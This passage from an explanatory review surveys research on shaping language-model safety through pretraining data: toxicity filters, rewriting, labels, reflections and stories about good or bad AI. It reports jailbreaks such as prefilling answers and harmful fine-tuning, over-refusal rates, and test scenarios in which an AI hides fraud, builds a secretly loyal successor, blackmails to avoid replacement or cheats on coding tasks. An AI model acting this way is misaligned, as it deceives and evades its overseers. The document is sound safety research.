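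The filters also disagreed. A list of slurs flagged a smaller share of the transgender mentions (3.5%) than of the cisgender ones (5.7%), while the list of sexual words did the reverse. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of sentences about Central Americans, but the Dolma classifier flagged only 8.1%. The choice of filter therefore strongly affects which groups disappear from the data.

Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a description of how to examine a wart, which one student wanted to keep as health information. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, so 88.5% is probably not the filters' normal error rate. The result still suggests that people who consider what is lost when a text is removed would remove much less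 than these filters do.

### What developers disclose

Some developers describe their quality filters in detail. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open model with 501 billion parameters, gives the amount of English web text left after each stage:

| Stage | Tokens left |
|---|---|
| Start | 100.8 trillion |
| After removing near-duplicates | 47.0 trillion |
| After simple rules | 14.9 trillion |
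| After quality classifiers | 6.7 trillion |

Reflection AI first separated pages on mathematics, code and science, because the usual filtering rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical text it wanted to keep. It also tested two popular quality classifiers on a small set of deliberately difficult pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. The DCLM classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 52%, where chance would give 50%. The company then trained its own classifier, which scored 91%. It chose between classifiers mainly by how much training computation each one saved, which is a measure of capability.

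Much less information was available about knowledge filters in August 2025. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, but none explained precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result. Stranisci and colleagues recommend that developers also publish how often their filters flag text about different groups.

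## Rewriting, annotating and adding text to make models safer

Removing a bad page from the training data also removes whatever a model could have learned from it. Several research groups have instead kept such pages and labelled them, rewritten them or inserted comments. Others have added new text about how AI systems behave. Most of these groups want models to stay safe after later training, since even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken an assistant's refusals.

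### Labelling good and bad sentences

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested an early, simple version of this idea. They split web documents into sentences and scored each one with Detoxify, a public toxicity classifier. They put a "good" label before the less toxic sentences and a "bad" label before the rest, then trained a small model (124 million parameters) to predict all of it. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" label.

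An ordinary model learns a mixture of both kinds of text:

$$p(x) = p(\text{good})\,p(x \mid \text{good}) + p(\text{bad})\,p(x \mid \text{bad})$$

The labels let the model learn the two parts separately, so a developer can ask for good text alone. Suppose 2% of sentences are toxic and the classifier misses a tenth of them. An ordinary model would write toxic sentences about 2% of the time. The labelled model would do so about 0.2% of the time, because the missed sentences carry the "good" label. (These numbers are invented.)

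In the experiment, the average toxicity score of the model's text fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with labels. Detoxify produced both the labels and the scores, so neither would reflect any kind of toxicity it fails to detect.

The researchers ran the same comparison for two other goals, avoiding leaks of personal information and following the style rules of the programming language Python. Filtering out the worst documents improved behaviour about as much as labelling did, but for these two goals it moved the model furthest from GPT-3. The researchers used this distance as a rough measure of lost capability. The models trained with toxicity and privacy labels were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage, but the labels lowered the score on a programming test.

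Labelling worked better the earlier it began. The score for leaked personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in roughly the last tenth. Models trained with labels from the start also resisted prompts designed to provoke bad text for longer, but their scores kept getting worse over ten rounds of such attacks. A model trained with labels has still learned to write bad text, so anyone who can supply the "bad" label could presumably make the model produce it.

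### One page through a rewriting pipeline

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web pages and other text, after rewriting some of the web pages. Two classifiers scored each page from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), and the researchers used the higher score. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, then rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 in forms such as podcasts and classroom lectures, with instructions to keep the facts and explain the risks.

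One of their examples is a page from an online image gallery showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The caption describes where the bodies of the three Black victims are and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rest of the page is image counts and an invitation to leave a comment. Nothing on the page is false, but it presents the killings without judgement.

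In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about the picture. The parent explains that it shows a lynching, that this is a painful part of the country's history, and that it had to do with racism. The model now learns about lynching from someone who condemns it, but it learns less about this particular lynching. The opening of the conversation, which is all the paper prints, doesn't mention the city, the year or the trade in souvenirs.

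The researchers instead had a language model turn each page that scored 4 or 5 into a conversation in which a user makes a harmful request and the assistant declines and explains why. They then had a model rewrite these conversations as educational articles, which they call moral education.

They also tried a method closer to Korbak and colleagues' labels. They scattered a warning marker through harmful pages, at about 5% of the positions in the text. When the trained model writes, a search procedure compares several continuations and discards the half most likely to be followed by the marker.

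To test the result, they gave every model the same post-training, including refusals, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The table shows how often the models then fulfilled harmful requests. Each row from the third onwards adds to the one above it.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests fulfilled | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
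| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| Plus warning markers and the search procedure | about 8% | not reported |

Before the mathematics training, all the models refused nearly everything, so testing only at that point would have shown no benefit from the rewriting. Restricting the data to harmless pages made the model less safe. The benchmark average hardly changed in any version, but some individual scores fell slightly. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, the score fell from 35.2% with the original text to 33.3% with rewriting, refusals and moral education. On school mathematics it fell from 7.0% to 4.7%, which may be due to chance at such low scores.

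The warning markers worked better when the model first saw them in pretraining. A model that saw them only in fine-tuning fulfilled about 30% of harmful requests after the mathematics training, compared with about 8% for a model that had them in its pretraining data.

Studies disagree about how much of this safety comes from refusing too much. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* tested Maini and colleagues' released model on other collections of such requests, and it refused 33.2% of them, about twice as many as the study's own models did. With the study's own post-training, the released model refused only 17.3% but became easier to attack. Part of its safety advantage therefore seems to depend on the post-training.

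### When to introduce the rewritten text

If a model should learn about harmful subjects in a careful setting, it may help to learn the basics first. Sam and colleagues used these same rewritten pages and refusals in their experiment, where introducing them partway through pretraining produced the safest models under ordinary sampling. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics, starting early mattered more, and introducing the rewritten text after 20% of pretraining worked best.

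With the search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at the beginning worked best in most tests. However, models were more resistant to one attack, which adds an optimised string of text to each request, when the start was partway through.

Introducing rewritten text early did not reduce capability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2% with rewritten text from the start, 36.7% after 20% of training, 35.6% after 60% and 36.1% with safe pages only. Most of the difference comes from TriviaQA, where the scores were 12.7%, 10.0%, 5.8% and 6.0%, in the same order. Maini and colleagues found the opposite effect on TriviaQA, where adding rewritten pages to safe ones lowered the score from 34.6% to 33.0%. The two sets of TriviaQA scores are so far apart that the tests must have differed in format, so it is unclear whether rewriting helps a model remember facts.

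Starting earlier also means more rewritten text in total, so this design can't fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. Sam and colleagues point out that more rewritten text didn't always make models safer, which suggests that timing matters too. But the same pattern could arise if rewritten text had both a benefit and a drawback that grew at different rates as the amount increased. A clean test has to vary the starting point while holding the total amount of rewritten text fixed.

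### Reflections in the assistant's own voice

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* left the original text of web pages unchanged and inserted short comments, called reflections, written in the first person by a model that followed a constitution, or written list of values. The researchers added reflections to every page that a classifier scored as harmful and to an equal amount of harmless text, about a tenth of all pages. Each reflection came at a random point in the page and responded only to the text before it. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up 0.55% of the training mix.

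The same special marker precedes each reflection and, in post-training, the assistant's answers. The researchers hoped the model would learn one consistent character from the reflections and later adopt it as the assistant, in line with the persona account of emergent misalignment.

They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. The same reflections appeared throughout pretraining for one model, only in midtraining for another, and in both for a third. They then tested the models on two-option moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients keep the drug.

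The model trained with reflections from the start chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one trained on them only in midtraining, and 18 points less often than one trained without them. Removing harmful pages instead of commenting on them gave no such improvement. The models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest.

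Under attack, all the models trained on reflections fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the models without them, and adding reflections only in midtraining worked at least as well as starting early. This fits Sam and colleagues' finding that safety text can strengthen refusals even if it isn't included from the first token. General capability stayed about the same, except for a small drop in the larger models trained on the reflections in midtraining.

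In a smaller experiment, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, starting early gave an advantage of only about 4 points on the dilemmas. If the advantage grows with scale, small experiments would underestimate the benefit of early reflections. But the researchers tested only two scales, and they changed the number of parameters and tokens together.

The results also depend on post-training. Performance on the dilemmas improved when the researchers rewrote the fine-tuning answers in the style of the reflections, using the same constitution and generator, but not when they used the original answers to the same prompts. A developer would therefore have to design both training stages together.

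They tested durability by training the finished models further on chemistry lessons. The share of direct harmful requests that the models fulfilled rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Their lead on the dilemmas shrank but did not disappear. Mixing in safety examples equal to 5% of the chemistry data brought the rate of harmful answers back to about 2%. This takes far fewer resources than changing the pretraining data, at least for developers who control the later training.

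The dilemma scores come from the probabilities that the models assigned to two written options, because models of this size often hedge when they answer freely. The scores show which action a model prefers in a written dilemma, not what it would do with access to real tools.

### How safe text can lead to harmful answers

A page can give a model the pieces of a harmful answer even if nothing on the page is harmful. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Beyond Safe Data* using an invented world of drugs and their effects, where they could control exactly what counted as harmful and what the model had read.

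The training text linked drugs and effects in two directions. Forward sentences, such as "drug B leads to heart failure", went from a drug to its effect. Reverse sentences went from an effect to a drug that causes it. The researchers treated forward sentences as safe even when the effect was bad, since patients need to know about side effects. They treated only reverse sentences about bad effects as harmful, because someone could learn from them how to hurt another person.

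They trained small models (135 million parameters) from scratch on different versions of this text and taught them to refuse harmful questions. They then tried to get around the refusals by supplying the first words of the answer and by fine-tuning the models on harmless data.

| Training text | Harmful answers, first words supplied | Harmful answers, after harmless fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% |
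| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Every sentence about a bad effect removed | near 0% | near 0% |
| Harmful sentences removed, safety verdicts inserted | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The training data for the model in the top row had no sentence that went from heart failure to a drug that causes it. But the data did state that drug B leads to heart failure, and it stated many harmless relations in both directions. The model could therefore learn to reverse a relation and apply this to drug B. The third row supports this explanation, since the harmful answers nearly vanished when the model no longer had information about which drugs had bad effects. However, accuracy on harmless questions also fell, from about 73% to 54%.

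The text counted as safe in this experiment still contained the dangerous fact, and only the direction of the question made it harmful. The result is compatible with the success of filters that remove a whole technical subject, because it doesn't show that a model can work out dangerous knowledge from text that lacks it. It also shows why such filters have to remove so much. A filter that deletes only instructions for causing harm, and keeps the medical facts behind them, may leave the capability in place.

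The verdicts in the last row come from the researchers' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divide each document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labels each segment either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. The label is added after the segment, and the text ends after an unsafe verdict. A model trained on this learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe.

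They repeated the experiment with real web text, using a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens. With verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, the model recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% when the verdicts appeared only in post-training, but it also raised slightly more false alarms. It resisted attacks better than both an ordinary model and the model released by Maini and colleagues, and it kept its general capability.

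Much of this protection disappears when someone other than the developer controls the model. In the main tests of fine-tuning, the developer mixed a few of its own examples into the user's data and prompted the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Without those two measures, the rate of harmful answers was 21% instead of 0% after harmless fine-tuning, and 80% instead of 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. The method works more like a built-in moderator than a change in the model's values, and a user with full access can turn it off.

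Another weakness of rewriting whole pages is that the model never practises responding well to a bad beginning. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by leaving the unsafe opening in place and having a finished model rewrite only the next 128 tokens. The finished model also judges the original continuation, the rewrite and the new model's own attempts, and training favours the best of them. Continuing to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model this way made it 18.5% safer and 36.2% more factual than standard pretraining did. The gain in factuality is unusual, since most of these methods target only harm. It also depends on the judge, whose mistakes and preferences the new model can inherit.

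### Stories about good and bad AI

A model might learn how an AI assistant behaves from what people write about AI. If much of that writing describes machines that deceive their makers, the model could come to act the same way, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment. Tice and colleagues tested this. Training on their documents about badly behaved AI made a model worse before post-training but better afterwards, much as toxic text can make toxicity easier to correct. The documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect.

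To make the documents, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 2,671 questions about situations described in essays, podcasts and blog posts about AI safety, each with a good and a bad action. In one, an AI has to design its own successor. The AI can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals, or make it loyal to the AI's own goals while pretending otherwise. For each question, other models wrote roughly 2,800 documents in which an AI takes the good action and as many in which it takes the bad one. The documents were news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

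They added one kind of document or the other, so that it made up about 1% of the training data. They also wrote 1,503 more questions from a textbook on AI safety, but made no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. For the last column, they prompted the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training data | Base model, questions with matching documents | Base model, textbook questions | After post-training, questions with matching documents |
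|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most AI-related pages removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good stories worked almost as well on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. They also had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. The researchers suggest that a model trained without such text has seen no discussion of why an AI might deceive anyone, whereas the good stories often describe an AI that weighs the bad action and rejects it. The bad stories had no effect on the textbook questions, so they are weaker evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the good stories are for self-fulfilling alignment.

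Developers may not need to add the stories from the beginning. When the researchers added them only in a short stage after midtraining, the post-trained model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when they added stories throughout. The late version used about a tenth as many story tokens.

The good stories lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 49% to between 45% and 47%. Tice and colleagues consider this drop minor, and some of it may be chance, since they trained each model only once. But with stories throughout training, scores fell from 85% to 74% on easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. PIQA offers two options, so 55% is close to guessing. The misalignment questions also offer two options, and the stories may have changed how the model chooses between printed options as well as which conduct it prefers.

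### The same stories in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same material on a stronger model. The researchers started with a model that had finished standard pretraining and was the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good stories, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and left a third without either. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and reasoning, but not safety training, which could have hidden the effect of the stories.

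The three models did equally well on graduate-level science questions and competitive programming. On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on good stories did best and the one trained on bad stories did worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

This order did not hold in more realistic conversations. The tests included prompts based on real ChatGPT conversations in which models tend to deceive, and a scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. The model trained on good stories and the model trained on bad stories scored about the same on all but two of these tests. The exceptions were the blackmail scenario, where the model trained on good stories behaved better, and a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing, where the model trained on bad stories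 did. Both models did at least as well as the one trained on neither, which suggests that training on stories about AI misbehaviour may matter more than how the stories end.

The researchers also tested the three models as agents, for example on programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The models' average results on these tests did not differ significantly.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
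|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar to o4-mini |
| Amount of stories | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | 340 million tokens |
| Stage | All of pretraining and midtraining, or only the end | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Post-training | Fine-tuning and preference training, with safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, without safety training |
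| Tests | Two-option questions | The same questions, conversations and agent tasks |

The two studies probably disagree mostly because they used different tests. Where they used the same questions, they found effects in the same direction. Tice and colleagues ran no realistic conversations or agent tasks because their models weren't capable enough, so they could not have seen the effect fade.

The amount of text alone is a less convincing explanation, because OpenAI's 340 million tokens are not far below the 500 million that were enough for the smaller model when added late. But they are a much smaller share of a larger model's training, and OpenAI says the dose may have been too low.

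The stage of training could matter more. OpenAI added the stories only after pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, reflections added equally late didn't improve choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, while reflections included from the start did. Perhaps text added late mainly changes behaviour in situations like the ones it describes, which would explain why late stories worked on questions close to their own content in both studies. Nobody has tested early stories in a model as capable as OpenAI's.

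Reinforcement learning is another possible explanation. OpenAI used it after training on the stories, while the other experiment didn't use it at all. Scores on most of the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, whichever stories the model was trained on. It can't be the whole explanation, because some of the difference on the original questions remained afterward.

Later results are also mixed. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), one group found that documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour on unfamiliar agent tasks and that the gains could persist through reinforcement learning. Another group found weaker effects when the model had to resist active pressure. Documents that explain a set of values may carry over better than stories about particular situations, but these experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

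### Separate controls for quality and values

The same models wrote the good and bad stories, in the same formats and about the same situations, so the stories differ mainly in what the AI does and why. Base models with 6.9 billion parameters took the bad action 9% of the time after training on the good stories and 51% after training on the bad ones. A quality classifier that responds to style and subject would probably give both sets similar scores, although neither study checked this. The resulting models also showed no clear difference on OpenAI's capability tests.

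The gallery page about Duluth poses the same problem in human writing. It is accurate, and a filter might reject it for the image counts and the comment box or keep it for the history, but neither decision would depend on the caption's lack of judgement. To control both capability and behaviour, a developer has to score each document twice, once for how much it teaches and once for the conduct it presents as normal. The developer can then, for example, delete a page that teaches nothing but add a comment to one that is informative and cruel.
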